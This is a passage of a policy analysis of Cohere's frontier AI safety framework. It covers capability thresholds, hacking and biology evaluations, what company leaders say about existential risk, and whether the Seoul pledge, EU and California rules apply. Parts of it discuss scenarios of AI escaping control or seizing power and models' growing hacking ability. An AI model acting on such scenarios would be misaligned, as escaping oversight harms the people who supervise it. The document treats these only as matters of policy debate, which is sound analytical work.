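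Cohere's objection concerns the likelihood of "these capabilities arising and leading to real-world harm". That phrase combines two probabilities:

- *p*, the chance that a model acquires the ability
- *q*, the chance of serious harm in a given year if a model has the ability and the company adds no safeguards

The overall chance of harm is roughly *p* × *q*. A forecaster needs both numbers, but the threshold applies only once the model has the ability, so the company can ignore *p* when it decides what to do at that point. It still needs some idea of *q*. If *L* is the size of the loss, *r* is the share of the risk that the safeguards remove and *C* is their yearly cost, the safeguards are worth having when

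*q* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cost $100 billion and that safeguards costing $10 million a year would halve the risk. The safeguards would be worthwhile if *q* were above 1 in 5,000. The company only needs to judge whether *q* is above or below that figure, not estimate it precisely. If the ability never appears, the company has spent money on testing without having to restrict anything.

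This answers only part of Cohere's objection. A company still has to describe the dangerous ability, find a test for it, and have some reason to think the ability would lead to harm. Cohere's complaint about unclear threat models applies to all three. If nobody can explain how a test score relates to an attack, a company can only guess where to set the threshold.

### When a threshold misleads

The biological trials show how this could go wrong. If a company had promised stronger safeguards once AI significantly increased the number of novices who completed the laboratory sequence, the models of mid-2025 would not have triggered them. But even if those models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of that size would have missed the effect 64% of the time. Managers might have taken the result as proof of safety. If the company had used the computer-based problems instead, models of the same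 generation would have triggered the safeguards by a wide margin.

Cohere can fairly ask which of these tests should count. A bad threshold might be worse than none if it gives people false confidence or needlessly keeps a useful model from doctors and researchers.

OpenAI has dealt with this difficulty by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under its policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that because of strong early results it "cannot rule out" this level. It therefore tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level. This approach can lead to unnecessary precautions for a model that turns out to be harmless,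 but it makes the company less dependent on a perfect test.

OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out a severe danger, whereas Cohere concentrates on other risks because it cannot measure such dangers reliably. Cohere's approach makes sense for modest harms, which a company can correct after they appear, but much less sense for irreversible ones.

Cohere accepts imperfect measurements elsewhere. For example, it used language models to judge Command A's safety. This was reasonable because a rough measure can still reveal a large problem, and so can rough tests for hacking or biological skills.

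### The cost of testing

Cohere's argument about limited resources is stronger. If all 153 people in the laboratory trial had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have worked nearly 24,000 hours in total. A company of about 800 people cannot run such a study for every model, and staff who prepare for unlikely disasters have less time to fix insecure code or biased summaries. Cohere warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could divert safety workers from near-term risks.

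But most models would not need a trial like that. A company can start with cheap tests and run more expensive ones only if the model does well. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work, or break into a simple practice network, is unlikely to be much help with a sophisticated attack. Once AISI had built its hardest range, the fastest successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra a little over five hours and about $50 of computing, by the estimate Thesis9 reports.

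Cohere could also ask an AI safety institute to test its models for catastrophic abilities, and it could promise to act on the results. Cohere writes in the framework that it cooperates with such institutes, for example by submitting its public models for benchmarks and red teaming. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced systems in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology.

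### Evidence from stronger models

Cohere could fairly reply that the most alarming results come from models much more capable than its own. A result for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence that Command A+ can do the same. Even GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve AISI's hardest range, and Command A+ failed three-quarters of a set of difficult command-line tasks.

If Cohere is right about this, though, committing to a threshold would be only a small burden. Its models would fall well below the threshold, cheap tests would confirm this, and no restrictions would follow. The commitment would be a greater burden for companies whose models are close to the threshold.

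The gap may also close faster than Cohere revises its framework. In 2025, AISI's internal tests found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the most advanced ones in hacking. By early 2026, AISI measured a smaller gap, though it cautioned that open models might take longer to match the more recent jumps. The Decoder reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Cohere is developing both skills in its business agents, so its models could become better at hacking even if the company doesn't intend it.

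Open weights also make tests run with safeguards switched off closer to real conditions, because a skilled user can weaken a downloaded model's refusals. Cohere would therefore need to measure what each open model can do with its refusals removed. Such tests exaggerate what most users could do with a model they can reach only through OpenAI's services.

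## What Cohere's leaders say about existential risk

Cohere's leaders doubt that AI will take over the world or wipe out humanity, and they think talk of it distracts people from existing harms. Chief executive Aidan Gomez has held this view since at least 2023, although he has changed his mind about how capable AI is and whether it threatens jobs. His doubts do little to justify the framework, because a company can dismiss an AI takeover and still worry that somebody will use its model to attack a power grid.

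### Gomez in 2023

Before co-founding Cohere, Gomez worked at Google Brain and co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other well-known technologists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI systems more advanced than GPT-4. Gomez criticised the letter in a Financial Times interview that June, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. He said that a pause was not plausible and that a takeover by a superintelligent AI was exceptionally improbable. He argued that spending all our time debating extinction was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space".

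Gomez wanted people to discuss two other dangers. Fake accounts indistinguishable from real people might flood social media with one opinion until it looked like a consensus, and chatbots might give medical advice without a doctor checking it. He saw "real room for regulation" of such risks.

Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission made on 22 October, calls existential fear a distraction and suggests that it is a "convenient" one for incumbents, the large companies that already dominate the market. In a more careful footnote, Cohere objects only to conversations that centre "overwhelmingly" on existential risk. Cohere also asks the government to buy AI from newer companies and to offer tax credits to businesses that do the same.

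Shortly before the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Gomez told the Guardian that existential risks should be studied but could distract politicians from immediate harms. This is the most defensible of his early statements, because it could be true even if an AI takeover were fairly likely.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the board members had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and had come to focus heavily on AI safety. In a letter to Cohere's staff on 22 November, Gomez criticised the movement's "self righteousness" and warned that people who believe only they can save humanity tend to be willing to take extreme actions. *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez slams effective altruism in wake of OpenAI scandal* (Brownell, 2023) reports that Cohere confirmed the letter.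 Gomez's warning is about how people who believe in a danger behave, and is not evidence for or against the danger itself.

### Four weeks after the pledge

Cohere signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024. Deschamps reports in *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* that Gomez gave two reasons for doubting doomsday scenarios at the Collision technology conference in Toronto on 18 June. He thought AI would take "a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly". He also said of the "sci-fi narrative" that AI would start to improve itself, manipulate people and seize power, "I just don't think it's true."

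Gomez also said he didn't foresee people losing their jobs to AI, though he accepted that some sectors would shrink. He pointed out that many countries had low unemployment and needed their workers to be more productive.

### Gomez in 2026

Two years later, Gomez had largely dropped the first of those reasons. On 26 June 2026, the host of Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* asked him whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, had already arrived. "In many respects, yes," he answered, adding that AI could basically exceed human ability at any problem people applied it to.

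He may have meant something fairly modest. In the same interview he said that models were good enough for 90% of what a business wants to do, and that the rest could take more than a decade of technical work. This is still a big change from 2024. His doubts about a takeover must now rest mainly on the belief that very capable systems won't seek power or escape control, and he has not explained in any detail why he believes this.

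Gomez had also become less confident about jobs. He said on the podcast that AI resembles people much more than a loom does, so it might displace more workers than earlier machines did. He hoped it wouldn't, but wanted governments to prepare, most likely with retraining programmes and possibly with a basic income or guaranteed jobs.

That month, Gomez most stressed the danger of depending on a few foreign companies. The US government had just restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, a Fortune opinion piece timed for the G7 summit, Gomez (2026) warned against the world "renting its future from centralized providers". He told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that customers need full control of the AI they depend on. On the podcast, he called a small pool of large technology companies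 a "single point of failure" for democracies. The phrase "biggest risk" comes from the podcast's description of the episode.

Events had just shown that this danger was real. Cohere also makes money by addressing it, since it sells models that customers run themselves and that Cohere cannot switch off.

Gomez still opposed a pause. At a Paris trade fair in the same week as the G7 summit, he called the idea "a very silly posture" and said Canada and Europe had to go "much, much faster", according to AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*.

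Gomez calls other labs' focus on building superintelligence "really dangerous" in *Forget 'superintelligence'*, an undated promotional page from Aston Martin Aramco, a Formula One team that Cohere sponsors with its technology. He more likely means that the ambition itself is harmful than that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, because he goes on to talk about disempowered people and overdependence on a few suppliers.

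### The argument of September 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that people in the industry feared AI could kill everyone. Others supported the warning, including Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development and asked the US government to relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety.

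Gomez replied on 13 September in Cohere's essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* "I do not downplay the risks," he wrote, and he agreed that AI needs guardrails. He objected to letting a few dominant companies set the rules for everyone else, which he called a cartel. He compared the proposal to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 1975 decision to give three credit-rating firms official status without publishing how others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

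The comparison is a good argument against letting the largest AI companies certify one another. It has no bearing on whether Amodei and Christiano are right about the danger, and a government could address the objection by writing the safety rules itself.

Gomez also warned in the essay that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, and that an AI that finds flaws in your code can find them in someone else's. This is his clearest public acknowledgement of a severe risk from what models can do. Two days later, at an investment summit in Toronto, he said that AI's risks were real but that a few Silicon Valley firms should not dictate how the world protects itself, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026). But *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reported that he also challenged doomsday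 predictions at the ALL IN conference that same week.

### Frosst and Pineau

Co-founder Nick Frosst has been more categorical than Gomez. He used to work for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has invested in Cohere and believes AI could threaten humanity. Frosst publicly disagrees with him. In October 2024, less than four months before Cohere published the framework, Frosst said that AI companies should stop chasing AGI if they wanted sustainable businesses, and that he did not think scaling up the present technology would ever achieve it (Balakrishnan, 2024, *Cohere’s Nick Frosst says it’s time to stop chasing artificial general intelligence*).

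He repeated this in *Can AI Do Good?*, an interview in the May 2026 issue of Maclean's. A month later, Gomez said that AGI had in many respects arrived. The two may define the term differently. BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous* reports that Frosst defined AGI as "treating a computer like a person" on a podcast in September 2025.

On the same podcast, Frosst said the worst rule a government could make would be to pick a "random benchmark", decide that it represented AGI, and shut down development of any model that reached it. This is close to a caricature of a capability threshold, and his objection suggests that at least one of Cohere's leaders dislikes such limits for reasons beyond the immaturity of the research. But Frosst was talking about laws against AGI, which are much broader than a company's promise to add safeguards if its model can help with a cyberattack.

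Frosst does accept one limit set in advance. When Maclean's asked about red lines in defence work, he said that Cohere follows the Canadian government's position that no machine should make autonomous decisions in a lethal environment. This rule limits how customers use a model but doesn't limit how capable the model may become. Still, Cohere evidently adopted it without needing mature research on how often such weapons would fail.

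In June 2026 Frosst spoke to trainees at an AI safety school that Cohere sponsored. *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future* (Romanska, 2026) reports that he dismissed scenarios in which machines escape their servers or become self-aware as unrealistic, and pointed instead to energy use, inequality and misinformation. He also gave a simple definition of safety: "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it." The preamble is the set of instructions a customer writes for the model before anyone uses it. A business could forbid hacking in its preamble, while a national security agency could allow hacking in order to test its own defences.

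Cohere's own practice is stricter than this, since customers cannot turn off its main models' protections against child sexual abuse material. Frosst's definition also works badly for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads Command A+ can write the preamble, including someone who wants to attack a hospital.

Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer, has talked more about which risks deserve attention than about whether a catastrophe is likely. In May 2026 she told AFP that Cohere's slogan was "ROI over AGI", meaning that it cares more about customers' return on investment than about human-level AI. AFP's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026) reports that she criticised people who had frightened the public about AI instead of helping it understand the real risks, which for her include job losses, data privacy and the security of infrastructure. She called workers'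 fears for their livelihoods "completely legitimate", which was closer to what Gomez said that June than to what he said in 2024.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

These statements mix three claims: that existential risk is unlikely, that it is a poor subject for public policy, and that dealing with it is not Cohere's job. Someone could accept any one and reject the others.

| Claim | Public support from Cohere's leaders | Does Cohere need it to defend the framework? |
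|---|---|---|
| Existential risk is unlikely | Strong: Gomez in 2023 and 2024, Frosst throughout | No: Cohere argues there that the research is immature, and calls long-term risks important |
| It is a poor subject for public policy | Strong: Gomez and the Senate submission in 2023; Pineau makes a similar point about public debate | No: the framework is a company's policy, not a government's |
| It is not Cohere's job | Weak: nobody says so outright | Yes, in some form |

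Gomez has called an AI takeover improbable but does not appear to have given a probability. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, so a risk being unlikely is not a sufficient reason for a government to ignore it.

The claim about public policy is better supported. Politicians have limited time, and in 2023 they could do more about fake accounts and bad medical advice than about a hypothetical superintelligence. But if existential risk should be studied and politicians are the wrong people to concentrate on it, someone else has to do the work, and the companies that build the models are obvious candidates.

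To defend its framework, Cohere needs a reason for leaving out catastrophic thresholds. Frosst comes closest to giving one when he says that a model should do what its deployer commands, which leaves the customer to decide what is dangerous. In its Senate submission, Cohere also asked for rules proportionate to a company's scale and sophistication, which could mean lighter duties for smaller developers. But in his essay, Gomez wants more companies to help set safety standards, and it would be strange for Cohere to demand a say in those standards while treating the worst risks as someone else's responsibility.

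Gomez and Frosst mostly reject scenarios in which AI itself escapes or seizes power, but many of the thresholds in other companies' frameworks concern people who use AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Even if both men are right about takeover, they have given no reason to think such misuse is unlikely, and Gomez now comes close to saying that its use in cyberattacks is likely.

### Conviction

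The simplest explanation for the framework's focus is that Cohere's leaders believe what they say. Gomez called extinction debates absurd 11 months before the Seoul pledge and 20 months before the framework appeared, so he did not invent the view to excuse a weak document. Frosst has defended it against his former mentor and before an audience of AI safety trainees. Cohere may also have received less publicity because of this view. When AFP asked whether warnings of doom would attract more attention, Pineau joked that "maybe we'd get a lot more air time".

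The leaders' convictions explain the framework's tone better than its contents. Believing that machines won't take over is no reason to skip a test for hacking. And if the leaders really believe that companies should follow the evidence, Cohere should have revised the framework as the evidence on cyberattacks grew stronger, but it has not, even since Gomez warned about cheap attacks. A new version with a cyber threshold would be good evidence that the leaders sincerely hold that principle.

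### Commercial positioning

Cohere also has business reasons to concentrate on data protection and everyday harms. Its customers in banking, healthcare and government ask about these, and Pineau said the focus on business clients shapes how the company thinks about risk. Her statement is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because she is the executive in charge of research and product development. Frosst has likewise presented rejecting AGI as a route to a sustainable business.

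The risks Gomez emphasises fit the same pattern. In 2023 he said that fear of extinction helped incumbents, and in 2026 that dependence on a few suppliers threatened democracies. Cohere sells an alternative to those suppliers. This does not make him insincere or wrong, since people often start companies to solve problems they believe in. Frosst accuses competitors of a similar commercial motive, saying in Maclean's that much of the alarm comes from people trying to raise lots of money. Anyone who distrusts warnings about AI because of commercial motives has equal reason to distrust reassurance.

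The weakness of this explanation is that business customers don't require a supplier to omit catastrophic-risk thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell to companies, and both have published thresholds. Cohere could have added a page on them without removing anything a bank wants to read. The best test would be how Cohere responded if a large customer or a government made catastrophic-risk testing a condition of a contract. Quick compliance would suggest that positioning is the main motive, while objections would suggest conviction.

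### Models behind the frontier

A third possibility is that Cohere sees no need for thresholds because its models are not capable enough to reach them. Gomez said in June 2026 that "we're not trying to compete at the very frontier", and called competing to spend the most money a losing race. He thinks most businesses are still catching up with models that are a year or two old. Cohere has also had far less money than its American rivals. BetaKit reported that it had raised about US$1.5 billion by September 2025.

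But Cohere's 2023 Senate submission, written before the framework, begins by calling the company a "frontier foundational model developer" whose models compete with those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The framework has "Frontier Model" in its title and does not argue that Cohere's models are too weak to be dangerous. Lagging models may explain why the omission has caused little trouble so far, but there is little evidence that they were the reason for it.

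If this explanation is right, we should expect Cohere to introduce thresholds as its models get closer to the dangerous abilities, and to be happy to publish tests showing that they are still far away. If its models caught up and it still set no thresholds, conviction or commercial positioning would be the better explanation.

### Why sign the pledge?

All three explanations have to account for Cohere's decision to sign a pledge about severe risks. A company that found the subject absurd, or considered its models too far behind to matter, would have had good reason not to sign.

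Cohere's leaders could sincerely hold their views on existential risk and still sign the Seoul pledge if Cohere understood "severe risks" to mean something broader or nearer than extinction. That is a fair reading, since the term also covers large cyberattacks. But Cohere would then have had to address those attacks, and its framework has no threshold for them either.

Commercial positioning explains the signature more easily. In 2023 Cohere told the Senate that it was the only developer of language models to have signed both the White House's updated voluntary commitments and the Canadian government's code of conduct. It listed this as a credential, alongside the quality of its models and its independence from the technology giants. A supplier to governments has an obvious interest in adding the Seoul pledge to that list, whatever its chief executive thinks of existential risk. No public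 record shows what Cohere's leaders discussed before they signed, so this is an inference, but it fits the company's behaviour before and after Seoul better than the alternatives do.

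## Whether Cohere's models fall within the pledge and the law

Cohere's strongest model is far behind the leading models, so the Seoul pledge's limits on dangerous models probably don't apply to anything Cohere offers today. Cohere still owed the public a framework with thresholds, because it promised one by a fixed date and later took credit for the promise. The law requires less of Cohere than the pledge does. Cohere has signed the European Union's code of practice, but the chapter on the most serious risks applies only to models that pose systemic risk under EU law. California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and Canada has only a voluntary code.

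### Command A+ against the leaders

The pledge defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In AGORA's copy of the text, every commitment about models applies only to frontier AI.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models independently, published the fifth version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, each worth a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* adds a result for November's leading model.

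| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Median for large open-weight models | – | 23 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 6 |

Artificial Analysis places Command A+ "among the least intelligent models", though it is fast and cheap to run. According to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere*, the company's newer coding model, North Mini Code, does no better and scores 3.

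The new index is hard, and Command A+ scores close to zero on some parts of it. Opper, an AI vendor, lists the model's score as 0% on FrontierCode 2.0, in which a change to real software counts only if the project's maintainer would accept it. A test this hard distinguishes the best models well but is a poor guide to whether a model can summarise a contract. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+ scored 37 on the easier version of the index in use in May. The fall from 37 to 6 comes from the change of test. But even at its launch, Command A+ was only level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

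Command A+ came first in May on one measure, avoiding false answers to factual questions. It answered 9% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 86% of the rest, which leaves about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions. Avoiding false answers is useful in a bank's assistant, but it does not make a model frontier AI.

### If only leading models count

On a literal reading of its definition, the pledge doesn't cover the models of a company behind the frontier, so such a company has no severe risks to assess and no thresholds to respect. Gomez's remark in June 2026 that Cohere was not trying to compete at the very frontier would then be close to a complete defence.

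The signatories did not specify how close a match has to be, which tests to use or when to apply them. If "match" meant scoring within 10 points of the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 50, would have fallen within the pledge in October but outside it in November, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, even though Google's model had not changed. The governments that announced the pledge can hardly have intended this.

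A sensible definition has to include a wider group of models. A margin of 20 points would include both Google's model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Command A+ would still miss it by 39 points. It is hard to think of a fair margin that would make Command A+ a frontier model.

The literal reading would also excuse several of the six original signatories for which METR had found no policy by December 2025. IBM and Samsung, for example, do not make models that rival OpenAI's best. Zhipu.ai would have a weaker excuse because in October its GLM-5.3 was one of the two leading models whose weights anyone could download. Whether the reading excused it would depend on the margin.

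A bigger problem is that the frontier moves while the danger from a given model stays much the same. If Cohere released a model in late 2027 as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 is now, and the leaders were far ahead by then, the literal reading would leave Cohere's model outside the pledge. Yet that model could help an attacker as much as today's best model could with the same safeguards. Better defences might make the same abilities less dangerous by 2027, but the pledge's definition does not take defences into account.

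### If signing created the duty

The other reading starts from the companies' undertaking to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The pledge has no exemption for a signatory whose models are not advanced enough. Cohere signed it, published a document with "Frontier Model" in its title, and linked that document to the Seoul pledge in the launch post. Cohere (2025) cited its signature again on 24 July, when it announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice. It listed the pledge as part of its "longstanding track record" in responsible AI and pointed to the framework when describing its commitment to safety.

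Outside researchers have treated Cohere's framework as a frontier safety framework. METR includes it in a comparison of frontier safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, against a median of 18% and a top score of 34% for Anthropic. These researchers chose companies because they had published frameworks, so Cohere's inclusion shows how the field sees the company but doesn't establish what it was obliged to do.

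A defender of the literal reading can reply that the framework was meant to show how a company develops *frontier* models responsibly, so a company without such models has nothing to show. This is reasonable as a reading of the text, but Cohere does not make the argument in the framework or the launch post, where one sentence would have been enough. And if the promise never applied to a company, it is hard to accept that the company can present its signature to customers and governments as a credential.

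The two readings conflict less if we separate publishing a framework from applying it to a model. Every signatory promised to publish a framework, but the limits in it apply only to models that are advanced enough. This view fits the text and the companies' behaviour best. It means that Cohere had to set thresholds by February 2025 but has not broken the pledge merely by releasing Command A+. IBM and Samsung also had to publish a framework, however weak their models.

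This view also works better if Cohere builds a stronger model. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. A company that waits until its model has caught up with the leaders will have already finished training it, and will have to set its limits while a product is waiting for release. The Canadian government expects its investment to help Cohere build far more advanced models, so Cohere has reason to set the limits now.

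### Estimating training compute

Lawmakers in Brussels and California avoided part of this argument by using training compute, which a developer can calculate without comparing its model with anybody else's. A common estimate for a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model reads. The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter and token. The model uses about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

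Command A has 111 billion parameters, according to Design for Online's *Cohere*, a directory entry for the model. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Training therefore takes about 6 × 111 billion, or 666 billion, operations per token and reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 15 trillion tokens.

Command A+, which Cohere calls its first mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula should count only its 25 billion active parameters. Counting all 218 billion would suggest that Command A+ reached 10²⁵ operations after 7.6 trillion tokens, when it would actually need almost nine times as many.

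| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ (EU) | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 111 billion | 15 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Command A+ | 25 billion | 67 trillion | 667 trillion |
| North Mini Code | 3 billion | 556 trillion | 5,556 trillion |

In its press statement, Cohere says Command A+ has 24 billion active parameters, which would raise the figure of 67 trillion tokens to 69 trillion. The important unknown is the number of training tokens, which Cohere does not give in the launch documents for Command A+ and does not appear to have published for Command A.

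Other developers' figures suggest a plausible range for the amount of training data. Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Alibaba about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Command A would be right at the European limit with 15 trillion tokens and well over it with 36 trillion, at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Command A+ would reach only 5.4 × 10²⁴ with 36 trillion, about half the limit.

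The formula leaves out some computing that EU lawmakers also wanted to count, namely what is used to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If Cohere had used Command A to generate 10 trillion tokens for its successor, this would have added about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Command A+ would then be at 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the limit but no longer by a comfortable margin.

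So the older, weaker model is more likely to have crossed the legal threshold. Hooker warned about this kind of mismatch when she criticised compute thresholds in 2024.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category mainly by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is nearly the Seoul definition, but the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, though it can argue that the model lacks these capabilities.

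Cohere would have a good argument of this kind for Command A, since even that model's successor is far behind the leading models. Cohere also has until August 2027 to comply for Command A, which came out in March 2025, because the Act gives developers until then for models they put on the market before August 2025. Cohere does not appear to have announced that any of its models has crossed the limit.

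The Commission can also designate a model below the limit, for example because of its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Cohere has 300 customers worldwide, but one customer may have many users, and people can use downloaded weights without registering with Cohere.

The code of practice, which has three chapters, gives developers a way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Cohere and Aleph Alpha as signatories without exceptions. The only exception it lists is for xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter cannot use the code to demonstrate compliance on that subject.

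| Chapter | Which models it concerns | Effect on Cohere now |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All general-purpose models | Applies |
| Copyright | All general-purpose models | Applies |
| Safety and Security | Models with systemic risk | None, unless a Cohere model has systemic risk |

Command A+ is almost certainly a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for models that generate text, and Command A+ would pass that after training on only 0.7 trillion tokens. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

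Cohere (2026) announced on 31 July that it had also signed part of a second EU code, on marking AI-generated content such as text and images so that people can recognise it. That code does not deal with weapons or cyberattacks.

The Safety and Security chapter would apply to Cohere if it trained a larger model. One with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would use 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Cohere would then have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management, as Stelling and colleagues describe. The chapter requires companies to decide in advance how much risk they will accept from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Version 1.0 of Cohere's framework would not satisfy the chapter. Cohere has therefore already agreed that, if its models grow, it will do much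 of what it considered premature in February 2025.

### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Cohere's models are probably well below this threshold. Even if trained on 36 trillion tokens, Command A would have used only about a quarter of that number of operations, and Command A+ about a twentieth.

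A developer above the compute limit has to publish a safety framework only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have lighter duties, such as publishing information about new models and reporting serious safety incidents. Growing at 165% a year, Cohere's annual recurring revenue would have reached $500 million in September 2026 if it had been about $189 million a year earlier. But recurring revenue projects current contracts over a full year, so in a fast-growing company it is higher than the previous calendar year's gross revenue, which California uses. Affiliates are companies under common control, so Aleph Alpha's revenue would count after the merger. The revenue of Schwarz Group, Cohere's lead investor, would count only if it gained control of Cohere.

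A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Cohere's framework would be particularly hard to enforce this way because it contains few firm promises.

### Canada

Canada, Cohere's home country, has put the least legal pressure on it over severe risks. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, five weeks before Cohere published the framework. Canada does not appear to have passed a comparable law since. Privacy and criminal law still apply to Cohere, but they do not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release.

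The merger with Aleph Alpha could give Germany a say as well. The Seoul signatories defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and Cohere plans to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The pledge has no rule for companies with headquarters in two countries.

Canada has a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI, from September 2023, which Cohere has signed. Unlike the pledge, the code covers generative systems with general-purpose capabilities whether or not they match the best, so a low benchmark score would not exempt Cohere's models. Signatories agree to assess foreseeable harms, including malicious use, and to take extra measures for systems they make widely available, including an outside audit before release. Cohere mentions no such audit in its press statement for Command A+, the model it made most widely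 available.

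## Checking the framework against the Seoul pledge, clause by clause

If the Seoul pledge applies to Cohere, the framework fails on the two points that matter most for dangerous models. Cohere sets no threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and it has no process for stopping a model it cannot make safe enough. The framework partly meets the rest of the pledge. Outside assessors accept that Cohere published a framework, but they rate it poorly.

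The pledge consists of an opening demand and eight numbered paragraphs. Cohere may do more in private, but the verdicts below cover only the framework's text, because the signatories agreed to publish a framework showing how they had met their commitments.

| Part of the pledge | What signatories agreed to do | Closest part of Cohere's framework | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening demand | Publish a framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit | The document as a whole | Partly met |
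| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life | Ratings of likelihood and severity; tests before launch | Partly met |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | The no-regression rule | Not met |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Security controls, filters and Safety Modes | Partly met |
| IV | Have a process for models that cross a threshold, including not releasing them | Fixing regressions before launch | Not met |
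| V | Keep investing in better risk management | Research and work on industry standards | Partly met |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | The chief scientist's final decision | Partly met |
| VII | Be open about how they carry out the commitments | Published model documentation | Partly met |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play | Outside testers and reviewers | Partly met, almost fully |

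### The opening demand: a focus on severe risks

Cohere published a framework, at most a day late. Whether the document is "focused on severe risks" is harder to judge, because the signatories did not define "severe". Cohere can point out that it rates the severity of child sexual abuse material as Very High and of malware as High to Very High, and both are severe harms by ordinary standards.

The rest of the pledge suggests that the signatories had larger dangers in mind. In AGORA's copy of the text, they agreed to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats". They also accepted that some risks could be a reason not to develop a model at all, and a company would be unlikely to abandon a model because it sometimes writes insecure code.

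Cohere's wording also counts against it, because in the framework the company uses "severe" to describe the risks that other companies focus on and Cohere does not.

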